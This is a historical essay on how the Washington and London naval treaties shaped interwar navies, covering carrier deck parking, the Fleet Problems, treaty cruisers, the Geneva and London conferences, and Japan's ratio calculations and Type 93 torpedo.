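Captain Joseph Mason Reeves was a battleship officer who had been the first captain of the collier *Jupiter*, which later became the carrier *Langley*. In 1925, in his fifties, he qualified as an aviation observer rather than a pilot and took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft squadrons, with *Langley* as his flagship.

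*Langley* then operated about 12 aircraft and a few utility planes, which her crew kept on the old main deck, under the flight deck. After each landing, the crew lowered the plane on the lift. Even at its lowest point, the lift stood three feet above the main deck, so a crane had to move the plane off before the lift could go back up. The next pilot had to wait in the air. To launch a plane, the crew reversed the process.

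Reeves kept the aircraft on the flight deck instead. Before a launch, the crew lined them up at the stern, and they took off one after another. Each pilot turned to starboard after leaving the deck to keep his turbulent wake away from the next plane, and take-offs could be less than ten seconds apart (Naval Gazing, 2025).

Landing was harder. If the crew parked each plane at the bow after it landed, the next could come in without waiting for the lift. But a plane whose hook missed the arresting wires meant to stop it would run into the parked aircraft. To prevent this, the crew raised a barrier of wires across the middle of the deck for each landing, then lowered it to let the plane taxi forward. Once all the planes had landed, the crew pushed them back to the stern for the next launch.

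*Langley* could now carry 34 to 36 aircraft on the flight deck and another six below. In an exercise in April 1928, she launched 35 in seven minutes for a mock attack on Pearl Harbor. Going from 12 aircraft to 36 raised her capacity from about one per thousand tons to about three. At *Lexington*'s 2.4 aircraft per thousand tons, the extra 24 would have required roughly 10,000 tons of new carrier, but Reeves added them without using any treaty tonnage.

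Deck parking made much more work for the deck crew, left aircraft exposed to the weather, and struck some experienced aviators as dangerous. The Americans used deck space they already had, while the British and Japanese navies mostly kept their planes in hangars. A Japanese designer who wanted more aircraft therefore had to find more hangar space. *Ryūjō* got her second hangar for this reason, and it made her unstable.

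According to Friedman's *Winning a Future War* (2017), the benefit was still evident at the Battle of Midway in June 1942, where three American carriers operated as many aircraft as four Japanese ones. Reeves's methods contributed by allowing the designers of the *Yorktown* class to count on the flight deck as parking space, and the ships' large hangars also helped.

### The Fleet Problems

The navy tested its carriers in the Fleet Problems, large exercises in which two forces fought a mock campaign and umpires ruled on the damage. *Langley* was not ready for the first exercise, in February 1923, so the 15 carrier planes that bombed the spillway of a dam on the Panama Canal were imaginary. The next year, *Langley*'s commander kept her planes close to the battleships, where they achieved little.

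Reeves was determined to show that they could do more. In the 1926 exercise, according to Bamford, his 14 aircraft flew for 116 hours and made 174 reports of enemy ships. They also made the first simulated bombing and strafing attack on a warship in a Fleet Problem. The aviators played down the attack afterwards, partly to avoid provoking the battleship officers who ran the navy, and partly because many of the aviators knew their planes couldn't yet carry bombs heavy enough to damage an armoured ship.

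*Lexington* and *Saratoga* first took part in Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, on opposite sides. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes the exercise as the first test of a carrier task force operating independently. Admiral William Pratt's Black Force, with *Saratoga*, was to put the Panama Canal out of action, starting from Magdalena Bay, Mexico, 2,750 nautical miles away. Vice Admiral Montgomery Taylor's Blue Force defended the Pacific side with *Lexington*, patrol seaplanes and shore-based army and navy aircraft. More than two-thirds of the navy's battleships and destroyers took part. *Langley* missed the exercise because of an engineering breakdown.

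Pratt planned to send a striking force of battleships, destroyers, a cruiser and *Saratoga* by a roundabout route near the Galápagos Islands, but the navy could not afford enough fuel for all the destroyers to take it. Reeves, by now a rear admiral in charge of Black's carrier aircraft, suggested sending *Saratoga* at high speed with a single cruiser, *Omaha*. Pratt agreed, so a shortage of fuel money helped bring about the first carrier task force.

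Taylor spread out his cruisers and destroyers to find Black at least two days before it could attack, and kept *Lexington* with his battleships for protection. On 25 January, misled by a wrong report of the Black battleships' position, *Lexington* began launching a strike while they were only 15 miles away, hidden in a squall. The Black battleships emerged and opened fire. By the rules she should have sunk, but the umpires wanted to keep her in the exercise, so they ruled her badly damaged, suspended her flying for a time and limited her to 18 knots.

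Meanwhile, *Saratoga* and *Omaha* ran into the edge of Blue's patrol line and "sank" a destroyer, but not before it radioed their position. The Blue cruiser *Detroit* came after them, and *Saratoga* "sank" her with her 8-inch guns, which rarely had such success. *Omaha* was running out of fuel, so *Detroit* changed sides and became *Saratoga*'s escort, but she kept reporting to Taylor, against the rules. He sent *Lexington* in pursuit, but at 18 knots she couldn't get close enough to find *Saratoga*.

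*Saratoga* began launching some 70 planes at 5:48 the next morning, about 140 miles from the canal. They reached the Miraflores and Gatun locks at about seven and took the defenders by surprise. The umpires ruled both sets of locks destroyed and the canal unusable. Black lost no planes to the enemy, though several ran low on fuel and had to land and surrender.

That morning, Blue battleships found *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" her at fairly close range, and a Blue submarine then "sank" her again. The umpires let her continue, and later the two carriers fought each other with their 8-inch guns at a range of about nine miles.

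Pratt thought the raid was worth the loss of the carrier. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the U.S. Fleet, devoted half his report to aviation and worried about how often the carriers had been in danger. The exercise supports both views. It showed that a fast carrier could get within range of a heavily defended target without the defenders stopping it. It is weaker evidence of how much damage the planes would have done, because the umpires ruled the locks destroyed and the aircraft of 1929 carried only light bombs.

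The exercise supported two opposing arguments about how to divide the remaining tonnage. Under the rules, both large carriers should have sunk within two days, with the loss of all 66,000 tons, which was an argument for more and smaller ships. But *Saratoga* had needed her speed to make the attack, and a ship like *Ranger* would have been slower. Congress authorised *Ranger* 18 days after the raid, when the navy had already settled on a small ship. The larger, faster *Yorktowns* came after several more years of exercises. By 1930 senior officers expected carriers to attack, and they criticised a subordinate who held *Langley* and *Saratoga* to a defensive role in that year's exercise.

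### Aircraft, aviators and war games

The treaty froze the number of large carriers for years, but a carrier's striking power changed whenever the navy replaced the aircraft aboard. In the United States, the Bureau of Aeronautics was responsible for designing and buying these aircraft. Congress created the bureau in 1921, and Moffett led it until his death in 1933. Because one office handled naval aircraft, engines and equipment, it could order carrier planes that were strong enough to survive hard landings and small enough to fit on a crowded deck.

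In June 1926 Congress authorised a five-year programme to give the navy 1,000 aircraft, which gave manufacturers a reason to invest in naval types. It also reserved the command of carriers for officers who had qualified as aviators or observers, so ambitious officers had a reason to learn about flying. Ernest King, who would lead the navy in the Second World War, qualified as a pilot the next year, at the age of 48, and later commanded *Lexington* and the Bureau of Aeronautics.

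Planes improved quickly, so by 1936 *Saratoga* could do far more damage with about the same number of them, although neither the treaty nor her tonnage had changed. According to Bamford, aircraft with heavier frames and more powerful radial engines, which have a ring of air-cooled cylinders, joined the fleet after 1927 and could carry heavier bombs. By the early 1930s the navy had a dive bomber, the Martin BM, that could deliver a 1,000-pound bomb. In 1936 *Saratoga* had 79 aircraft assigned to her, almost exactly her original capacity. They included 18 fighter-bombers, 18 dive bombers and 18 torpedo bombers.

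Officers also had to work out how to use aircraft that did not exist yet. They did much of this at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where students played out campaigns against Japan under detailed rules. The rules allowed for better aircraft than the navy had, so players could see what might be possible a few years later. Friedman argues that the games served as the navy's laboratory. Their results influenced the Fleet Problems, and the navy revised the rules based on experience in those exercises.

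Friedman credits the games with several practical changes. Heavy aircraft losses in the games encouraged the navy to set up programmes before the war to train enough pilots. Flight decks were also often knocked out, and the early rules assumed that a damaged carrier would need a shipyard and miss the rest of the campaign. In response, the navy sought flight decks that crews could repair quickly at sea. During one game, another student, Commander Roscoe MacFall, devised the circular formation that Nimitz tried with *Langley*.

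It is hard to establish how much of the navy's progress was due to the games. Friedman, who studied all the surviving games of the senior course rather than a few famous ones, calls their contribution "enormous, and perhaps decisive". But officers moved between Newport, the fleet and the planning staff, so an idea from a game might also have come from an exercise. Friedman also notes that many officers in the fleet were sceptical and that the college had its greatest influence only from 1930 to 1934, mostly while Pratt was the navy's professional head. The building programme the navy proposed in 1939 and 1940 still favoured battleships.

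Kuehn argues that senior officers largely agreed and that the General Board valued aviation as part of a balanced fleet. He rejects the idea of a long fight between "battleship admirals" and "air admirals". The record of the 1920s fits his view fairly well. Pratt and Samuel Robison, neither an aviator, backed experiments with carriers, although Bamford's account of the caution in the early exercises shows that not everyone was as willing.

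### Japan's massed strikes

The Japanese navy set up its own aviation department in 1927 and formed its first carrier division the next year. In 1932 it began a programme to replace foreign designs with Japanese ones. By the end of the decade it had excellent carrier fighters, dive bombers and torpedo planes, and long-range land-based bombers. Cho concludes that the new technology made this progress possible, the response to the naval treaties drove it, and war in China refined it.

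Japanese officers were particularly aware of how easily a carrier could be disabled. During the 1930s they came to believe that their carriers should find and attack the enemy's before anything else. Many wanted to keep their carriers well apart, so that an enemy scout who found one would not find them all. But aircraft from scattered ships had trouble meeting in the air and attacking together.

In the war with China, which began in July 1937, small groups of Japanese naval bombers attacked without fighter escorts and suffered heavy losses. The navy learned to send large formations protected by fighters. To do this at sea, it needed several carriers close together under one commander, and in April 1941 it put most of its carriers into the First Air Fleet. Eight months later, as Edwards describes, six of them launched a first wave of 183 aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

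Four of the six carriers were *Akagi*, *Kaga*, *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*, which Japan had begun while the limits were in force. The other two, *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, were large new ships laid down after the limits expired. The massed strike did not depend on the carriers' tonnage, and the U.S. Navy, which had more carrier tonnage under the treaty, had not yet adopted it on that scale. But Japan was poorly prepared to keep fighting after the first strike. Friedman argues that its navy prepared for a single great battle rather than a long campaign, and did not train enough pilots to replace the ones it lost.

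## Why did competition move to cruisers, and what did the 1930 treaty change?

The Washington treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and carriers, but not of cruisers. Cruisers were medium-sized warships that scouted for the battle fleet and either protected merchant shipping or raided it. During the First World War, most of them weighed 7,500 tons or less. Within five years of signing the treaty, all five powers had begun building cruisers close to its limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. These ships became known as treaty cruisers.

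### How 10,000 tons became the standard size

Historians often trace the limit to Britain's *Hawkins* class, 9,750-ton ships with 7.5-inch guns, designed during the war to hunt German raiders across the oceans. Two were still unfinished when the Washington conference met, and a lower limit would have ruled them out.

Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, traces the cruiser limit to American plans. Hughes proposed 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns in line with the General Board's advice, and the board had received a plan for ten cruisers of that size in 1920. The two explanations are compatible, because the American plan grew out of the British *Hawkins* class, which had impressed American officers serving in London. The limit roughly matched the ships the British navy already had and the American navy wanted, so neither had to give anything up.

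Limiting only the size of each cruiser gave every navy a reason to build up to that limit. A cruiser with 6-inch guns, firing shells of about 100 pounds, would probably lose to a treaty cruiser firing shells of about 250 pounds. A cap on total cruiser tonnage would have forced navies to give up smaller ships to get large ones, but without it, large ships only cost more money. The battleship holiday also left cruisers as the largest gun-armed ships that most of the powers could start building. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* adds that France and Japan took particular advantage of the freedom to build cruisers, to make up for their small battleship quotas.

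In 1923 Japan began a programme of four treaty cruisers, and the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, hoped that building cruisers would ease unemployment in the shipyards. The Labour government that followed him in 1924 cut the first batch from eight to five. The U.S. Navy had commissioned no cruisers between 1908 and 1923, and the General Board asked for sixteen of 10,000 tons. Congress authorised eight in December 1924 but did not yet fund them. By the summer of 1927 the magazine Time was blaming the Washington limit for a new type of "super-cruiser".

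### What fitted into 10,000 tons

The table shows each navy's first treaty cruisers as designed. Armour and speed are approximate, and the last column counts every cruiser of about 10,000 tons that the navy built with 8-inch guns.

| Navy | First class (ships) | Main guns | Side armour, inches | Speed, knots | All treaty cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Australia | *Kent* (7) | 8 | 1 over the engines, 4 around the magazines | 31.5 | 13 |
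| Japan | *Myōkō* (4) | 10 | 4 | 35.5 | 8 |
| France | *Duquesne* (2) | 8 | no belt, about 1 around the magazines | 34 | 7 |
| Italy | *Trento* (2) | 8 | 2.75 | 35 | 7 |
| United States | *Pensacola* (2) | 10 | 2.5 to 4 | 32.5 | 18 |

None of these ships had side armour that could reliably keep out an 8-inch shell at ordinary fighting ranges. Designers had to fit the guns, engines and armour into one fixed weight, and the engines needed for high speed took up much of it. As a rule of thumb, the power a ship needs rises with at least the cube of its speed. The *Kent* class had 80,000-horsepower engines for 31.5 knots, while *Myōkō* had 130,000 horsepower for 35.5. The French devoted so much weight to speed that *Duquesne* had almost no armour. *Myōkō* seems to have escaped this trade-off partly by weighing well over 10,000 tons.

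The British soon had doubts about the type. Admiral John Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland in 1916, had concluded from the war that poorly protected ships, even with heavier guns, were no match for well-protected ones. According to Fanning, an Admiralty report of October 1926 also found that the new 8-inch guns couldn't keep up a high shell velocity for more than a few rounds. Earlier that year the Admiralty's controller, who was responsible for shipbuilding, had suggested guns of 7 or 7.5 inches instead, both to save money and because he thought the new cruisers had too much armament and too little protection. So by 1927 Britain had technical and financial reasons to prefer a smaller cruiser, as well as the strategic ones it gave in public.

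The Americans stuck with the 8-inch gun for their cruisers. The General Board's studies in the early 1920s found that the 6-inch gun fired faster, because sailors could load its shells by hand, while the 8-inch gun did more damage and was slightly more accurate beyond 8,000 yards. The board believed a ship should carry the heaviest armament possible for its size, and it thought 6-inch guns were too light for a 10,000-ton cruiser.

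The board also wanted a range of 10,000 miles, so protection suffered. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, reports that the board accepted armour sufficient only against 5-inch shells for the next cruisers, despite the concerns of Rear Admiral George Rock, the navy's chief constructor. The board assumed that only a battleship or another 8-inch cruiser could get close enough to do serious harm, but four other navies were building 8-inch cruisers. The last full class of American treaty cruisers, the *New Orleans* class, however, had a much better belt, about 5 inches thick.

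In 1930 the board also dropped torpedo tubes from American heavy cruisers. It had no battle experience of cruisers firing torpedoes, and it wanted the weight for armour, aircraft and 5-inch guns. Japan kept its cruisers' tubes and was developing a far better torpedo for them.

Reports from the first American ships reached the board in 1931. Admiral Frank Schofield, who commanded the U.S. Fleet, complained of their "acrobatic characteristics", saying they rolled too badly to launch and recover their aircraft at sea. At long range, only an observer in an aircraft could see where the shells were landing, so the rolling cancelled much of the advantage of the 8-inch gun. The board asked for bilge keels, long fins along the bottom of the hull, to reduce the rolling.

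### The Geneva conference of 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined and sent only observers. The British, American and Japanese delegates met from 20 June to 4 August 1927 but failed to reach a deal, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers.

The Americans proposed applying the Washington ratio to total cruiser tonnage, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. They planned to build 25 large cruisers, which would use exactly 250,000 tons, a match that Naval Gazing (2019) describes as convenient. The non-fortification clause had left them few bases in the western Pacific, so they wanted ships that could travel far without refuelling.

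Britain wanted 70 cruisers. It proposed a 5:5:3 ratio for the large ones, then a limit of 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns for all future cruisers, with no set total. Jellicoe, now a British delegate, said that a fleet needed five cruisers for every three battleships, so Britain's fifteen battleships needed 25. Of the other 45, twelve would be refuelling or under repair at any time, leaving 33 to guard 80,000 miles of sea routes, or about one for every 2,500 miles.

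The calculation was weaker than it looked. Jellicoe admitted that the navy had no conceivable way to stop raiders from attacking shipping, and Fanning points out that this meant 70 cruisers would also be too few. Winston Churchill, who was responsible for the budget, had already asked the Admiralty why it wanted 70 and received contradictory answers.

But the difference between Britain and the United States was real. Arthur Balfour had explained it at the Washington conference by asking the Americans to imagine that their western states lay 10,000 miles across the sea and that the centre of their country was a crowded island dependent on imported food. A newspaper held by the National Library of New Zealand reprinted his words as the Geneva talks ended.

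The same limit on total cruiser tonnage would have suited the American navy better than the British. In early July the Americans said they would go no higher than 400,000 tons, which was enough for 40 cruisers of 10,000 tons, far more than they planned. Britain intended to have 15 large cruisers, which would have left 250,000 tons, enough for only 33 of its proposed small ones, or 48 cruisers in all. The British asked for about 600,000 tons. This shocked the Americans, who had come to cut tonnage and insisted on parity with Britain.

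Britain and the United States also disagreed about guns. A large passenger liner could carry 6-inch guns in wartime but not 8-inch ones, and Britain had by far the most merchant ships. The *New York Times* correspondent at Geneva called the British preference for 6-inch cruisers a trick to protect armed merchantmen from attack. British officials replied that the Americans had no technical reason to reject a 7,500-ton cruiser, since it could travel 7,000 to 8,000 miles at cruising speed. Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, privately called the small cruisers "woolly lambs".

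Britain and Japan worked out a compromise. Britain and the United States would each have 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, and Japan would have 325,000. The two larger navies could each have twelve treaty cruisers and Japan eight, while new light cruisers could carry only 6-inch guns. Schofield, then an adviser to the American delegation, would rather break up the conference than give way. He rewrote the delegation's cable to Washington to remove the arguments for concessions, and the Americans rejected the plan.

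Both sides contributed to the failure of the Geneva talks. The Spectator (1927) blamed the Americans for refusing to "move one inch" from total tonnage, but the British cabinet also recalled its delegates just when William Bridgeman, one of their leaders, thought the talks had reached a critical stage. Bridgeman would have compromised on the guns, but Churchill and Admiral David Beatty, the head of the navy, persuaded the cabinet to insist on the 6-inch limit. Fanning attributes the failure mainly to Coolidge and Baldwin, who took little interest in a deal. Coolidge cabled, "Let blame fall where may." American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attack the British position in Geneva, but Fanning finds that he made little difference.

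Churchill had predicted that without a treaty the Americans would probably build about ten cruisers, too few to harm Britain. In February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen, in the same act that provided for the carrier *Ranger*.

### The 1930 limits

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald's Labour Party took office in Britain that June. Both wanted a treaty more than their predecessors had. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, governments had also concluded from Geneva that naval specialists could not reach agreement by themselves and should only advise.

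The cruiser dispute had narrowed by the time the London conference met in January 1930. The Americans wanted 21 cruisers with 8-inch guns, and MacDonald offered 15. They settled on 18 in February. The American delegates had worried that if they took 21, Japan would ask for more, and then Australia and New Zealand might build more. Britain gave up its demand for 70 cruisers and accepted a total that allowed for about 50.

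The treaty divided cruisers by their guns. Heavy cruisers had guns above 6.1 inches, and light cruisers had guns of 6.1 inches or less. The odd figure is 155 millimetres, a calibre the French navy used. These were the most tons each navy could have on 31 December 1936, according to the treaty text on NavWeaps:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
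| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Maximum number of heavy cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The heavy cruiser totals for Britain and Japan matched the ships they already had or were building. Japan's 108,400 tons covered eight ships of 10,000 tons and four older ones of 7,100. Britain's total covered thirteen of 10,000 tons and two of 8,400. Neither navy could start another heavy cruiser until an old one was due for replacement. The *Hawkins*-class ships, whose size had influenced the 1922 limit, now counted as heavy cruisers because of their 7.5-inch guns. The treaty provided for Britain to dispose of two of them in 1936.

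The United States had more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones, so the negotiators needed a way to compare the two types. The Americans had hoped for a "yardstick", a formula for measuring a big new ship against several small or old ones. Both delegations agreed in London that this was impossible, but they put a rough exchange rate into the treaty. The United States could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light ones, so a ton of heavy cruiser was worth about a ton and a half of light cruiser. If it exchanged all three, its cruisers would total 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's.

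Japan's heavy cruiser ratio was slightly better in practice than the table shows. The United States agreed not to complete its seventeenth heavy cruiser before 1937 or its eighteenth before 1938, by which time the treaty would have expired. It would therefore have at most sixteen in 1936, leaving Japan with about 68 per cent of the American tonnage. That was close to the 70 per cent the Japanese navy wanted, but many Japanese officers still hated the terms.

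The London treaty also revived the destroyer limits that technical experts had agreed on at Geneva. An ordinary destroyer could not exceed 1,500 tons, but up to 16 per cent of destroyer tonnage could go into larger ships of up to 1,850 tons.

France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept these totals. Italy demanded equality with France, and France refused because it had interests in the North Sea and the Far East as well as the Mediterranean. The Italian foreign minister, Dino Grandi, said he would be shot at the first station across the border if he went home with the French terms. France also wanted the right to build ten heavy cruisers and a promise of security that the United States would not give.

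Britain needed protection in case France and Italy built freely. Article 21, an escalator clause, let any of the three bound powers exceed its totals if it judged that new ships built by an outside power endangered its security. A power using the clause had to tell the other two what it was adding and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

### Large cruisers with 6-inch guns

The 1930 treaty capped the number and total tonnage of heavy cruisers, but the only limit it added for individual light cruisers was on gun size, so each could still be as large as the old maximum of 10,000 tons. British delegates had seen the danger in this and proposed a limit of 6,000 to 7,000 tons in February 1930, but Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, refused to consider anything under 10,000.

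The result was a second race, in cruisers as large as the heavy ones but with many more, smaller guns. Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so in October 1931 it laid down *Mogami*, the first of four ships, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets. Japan declared her at 8,500 tons and designed her to reach 37 knots.

Price's account of the General Board's hearings shows that work on the American *Brooklyn* class began before Japan laid down *Mogami*, though the class is often described as a reply to that ship. In 1930, the board set out the requirements for a 10,000-ton cruiser with twelve 6-inch guns and a range of 10,000 miles. The London treaty had already given the Americans a reason to build such a ship, since they had 143,500 tons to fill and could not use 8-inch guns. When the navy learned about *Mogami*, it added a fifth turret, for a total of fifteen guns.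 It built nine ships to this pattern, seven of the *Brooklyn* class and two close relatives.

These ships carried the armament the board had dismissed in the 1920s as a violation of principle. New guns and quicker loading made it formidable. An American 6-inch gun of the late 1930s could fire roughly eight rounds a minute, and an 8-inch gun three or four. Fifteen 6-inch guns, firing shells of about 100 pounds, could therefore fire about 12,000 pounds a minute, compared with about 8,000 for nine 8-inch guns. The 8-inch shell still penetrated more armour and was more effective at long range, but the light cruiser had the advantage in a fast fight at closer range, particularly at night.

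Britain responded to *Mogami* most reluctantly. It wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes, so it had been building light cruisers of about 7,000 and 5,200 tons. Apart from ships already under construction, the 1930 treaty let it complete only 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers by the end of 1936. That was enough for thirteen ships of 7,000 tons, but only ten of 9,100 tons, the size of the first Town-class cruisers. The Town class entered service from 1937, with twelve 6-inch guns and about 4.5 inches of side armour. They were good ships, but Britain had spent ten years trying to prevent the construction of such cruisers. The second London treaty of 1936 limited new light cruisers to 8,000 tons, as Britain wanted, but Japan did not sign it.

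Japan had designed *Mogami* so that it could later replace each triple turret with a pair of 8-inch guns. The treaty classified cruisers by the guns they carried, so a ship with 6.1-inch guns counted as a light cruiser even if the navy had planned for larger ones. Japan made the change to all four ships of the class in 1939 and 1940, when no limits bound it any longer. It also completed *Tone* and *Chikuma*, which it had begun as light cruisers under the treaty, with 8-inch guns. Those six ships raised its total from twelve heavy cruisers to eighteen, the same number as the United States.

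### The flight-deck cruiser

The London treaty allowed navies to fit flight decks to some of their cruisers, which led to designs for an unusual hybrid of cruiser and aircraft carrier. The American share of the allowance was enough for eight such ships of 10,000 tons each.

Rear Admiral Moffett wanted all eight. With about 24 aircraft each, they would have carried 192, as many as two and a half *Rangers*. Admiral Pratt, by then the navy's professional head, wanted to build one and test it extensively first. Rear Admiral Mark Bristol, who chaired the General Board, agreed but had little enthusiasm for the idea, writing privately that "the tail is wagging the dog and aircraft is the tail."

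In 1931 the Bureau of Construction and Repair presented a plan for a ship with nine 6-inch guns forward and, behind them, a 350-foot flight deck set at an angle to the hull. She would make 32 knots and have a range of 10,000 nautical miles. The angled deck was advanced, since carriers did not adopt one until the 1950s. But the ship would have six fewer guns than *Brooklyn*, and her flight deck would be less than half as long as *Lexington*'s.

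The board shelved the plans in 1932, after Hoover halted new naval construction. When Franklin Roosevelt's government provided money for ships the next year, the navy spent it on ordinary carriers and cruisers. Moffett died in the crash of the airship *Akron* in April 1933, and Price thinks the project faded partly because it had lost its strongest supporter.

Another problem was that flight-deck cruisers counted against the cruiser total, so each one would have taken the place of a cruiser with a full set of guns. The board considered the shortage of cruisers the fleet's most serious weakness.

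The navy was still considering flight-deck cruisers after the treaty that had encouraged them expired. Naval Historical Center's *Proposed Flight Deck Cruiser* describes a December 1939 plan for a 12,000-ton ship with 24 to 36 aircraft and only three 8-inch guns. No tonnage limit applied by then, but the navy still did not build it. In 1942 it began converting nine unfinished light cruisers into small aircraft carriers, with full flight decks and no 6-inch guns.

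## What else did navies develop where the treaties set no limit?

Neither treaty limited torpedoes, training, land-based aircraft, engines or tankers. Japan put much of its effort into weapons and methods that might make up for its smaller battle fleet. The United States worked on ships that could operate far from home, because the non-fortification clause stopped it from building up its bases in the western Pacific.

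### Why Japan wanted 70 per cent

The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of American capital ship strength and got 60. Under the treaty's totals, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the maximum size. Because of how they expected fleets to fight, Japanese officers thought such a small gap could decide a war.

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known model of this kind of battle in 1914. In it, all the ships are equally good, each can fire at any enemy ship, and a fleet loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. A larger fleet fires more shells and has more ships to absorb the enemy's shells, so its fighting strength is proportional to the square of its size. If a fleet of A ships destroys a smaller fleet of B ships, it has √(A² − B²) ships left.

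Suppose the American fleet has 10 ships and arrives in two equal halves. A Japanese fleet of 7 beats the first half with √(49 − 25), or about 4.9, ships left, and meets the second half on almost equal terms. A fleet of 6 has only about 3.3 ships left after the first battle and loses the second. To break even, Japan would need √50, or about 7.07, ships, close to 70 per cent of the American total. But if the whole American fleet arrives together, Japan loses with either 6 or 7 ships.

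Japanese planners may not have reached their figure this way. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes the early argument as a simple comparison of seven ships with five. The Panama Canal, which opened in 1914, made it easier for the Americans to combine their ships, so the planners needed another basis for their argument.

A study by the historian Sadao Asada in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) finds that Japan obtained a confidential American war plan in October 1920. From such reports, the Japanese Naval General Staff concluded that the US Navy needed at least a three-to-two advantage to advance across the Pacific. If Japan's fleet were 70 per cent the size of the American fleet, the Americans would have an advantage of 1.43 to 1, slightly less than they needed. At 60 per cent, they would have 1.67 to 1. Katō Kanji, who had opposed the 60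 per cent ratio at Washington, thought the two navies disagreed about the ratio because they had made the same calculations.

The calculation was still only a rough guide, because it treated ships as interchangeable and assumed that Japan would fight near home. The military historian Bailey notes that the planned site of the battle kept moving east between 1907 and 1940, while the ratios hardly changed. Each move east would have reduced the advantage of distance that Japan's 70 per cent figure depended on.

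Lanchester's model also suggests that six Japanese ships could match seven only if each were (7/6)², or about 1.36, times as effective. Since the navy could not have the seventh ship, it tried to make up the difference with better weapons and training.

### The plan to wear down the American fleet

Under its 1918 plan, Japan would seize the American naval base on Luzon, in the Philippines, and wait for the American fleet to cross the Pacific. According to NavWeaps, the Japanese navy planned to fight that fleet in three stages. Submarines and surface raiders would weaken it on the way. Fast battleships, heavy cruisers and large destroyers would then attack at night, and at dawn the main battle line would destroy the remaining ships. During the 1930s the Japanese navy added long-range bombers to the first stage.

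Japan would have to sink or cripple three in ten American battleships to make the numbers equal by dawn if it had the 70 per cent ratio, and four in ten if it had 60 per cent.

Much of this thinking was older than the treaties. *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* (U.S. Naval Institute) traces it to three instructors at the Naval Staff College in Tokyo between 1900 and 1912. *Japanese Naval Preparations for World War II* (Hirama, 1991) argues that limits on armament had shaped the navy's strategic outlook from the beginning, before any treaty set them. But after 1922 the navy knew roughly how far behind it would be and for how long. Katō Kanji became vice-chief of the Naval General Staff that year, and in 1923 a revised national defence policy named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy of both the navy and the army.

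### The oxygen torpedo

An ordinary torpedo of the time burned its fuel in compressed air. Nearly four-fifths of air is nitrogen, which does not help the fuel burn and leaves a visible trail of bubbles. A flask of pure oxygen holds about five times as much oxygen as a flask of air at the same pressure, so a torpedo that uses it can go further or faster. Its exhaust is mostly steam and carbon dioxide, which largely disappear into the water.

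High-pressure oxygen can make even a trace of oil in a pipe explode. According to NavWeaps, Japan began experimenting with it in 1917 and gave up the next year because of repeated explosions. In 1926 Ōyagi Shizui, a Japanese officer in Britain, heard that the British were using oxygen in the torpedoes for *Nelson* and *Rodney*, the two new battleships that the Washington treaty allowed them to build. Those torpedoes actually used air with extra oxygen, but his report led the Japanese navy to try again. The torpedo factory at Kure had a working all-oxygen model in 1933. The engineers reduced the risk of explosion by starting the motor on ordinary air and gradually switching to oxygen. The Tides of History (2019) dates the early experiments to 1924, but also attributes the later work to a mistaken belief that the British were ahead.

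The navy called the new torpedo the Type 93. The Naval Submarine League notes that designers could improve a torpedo by making it bigger or by using new technology, and that Japan did both. The Type 93 was 24 inches wide, compared with 21 inches for most foreign torpedoes, so it had about 30 per cent more volume per foot of length. It had a 1,078-pound warhead and could travel about 11 nautical miles at 48 to 50 knots, or more than 21 nautical miles at 36 to 38 knots. The Mark 15 torpedo on American destroyers could travel about 3 nautical miles at 45 knots.

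Hitting a ship from so far away was difficult. Even at its highest speed, a Type 93 took about 13 minutes to travel 11 miles, and a ship moving at 20 knots would cover more than four miles in that time. The Japanese therefore planned to fire large numbers of torpedoes across the enemy's path. At the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, Japanese ships fired more than a hundred torpedoes in daylight, mostly at long range, and sank only one destroyer. That night the treaty cruisers *Nachi* and *Haguro* fired twelve at closer range and sank two Dutch cruisers.

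The treaties did not require governments to report how well their torpedoes performed, but the Americans learned about the Type 93 anyway. *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017) recounts that a Japanese informant described the weapon to the American naval attaché in Tokyo in 1940. The navy's intelligence office considered the source impeccable, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for weapons, dismissed the report. It didn't think Japan could have built a better torpedo than the American ones, and it considered compressed oxygen too dangerous to use.

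### Night fighting

Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, who had won the Battle of Tsushima, reportedly told officers upset by the Washington treaty that it set no limit on training. The Japanese fleet practised heavily at night, when a larger battle line could not make full use of its long-range guns. Crews trained with powerful binoculars, searchlights and star shells, which burst in the air to light up a target. A ship could also fire torpedoes without revealing its position through gun flashes.

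In August 1927 ships without lights practised a night torpedo attack near Cape Mihonoseki, in western Japan. The cruiser *Jintsū* rammed and sank the destroyer *Warabi*, and another cruiser hit a second destroyer. About 120 men died. Katō Kanji, who now commanded the fleet, continued the night exercises.

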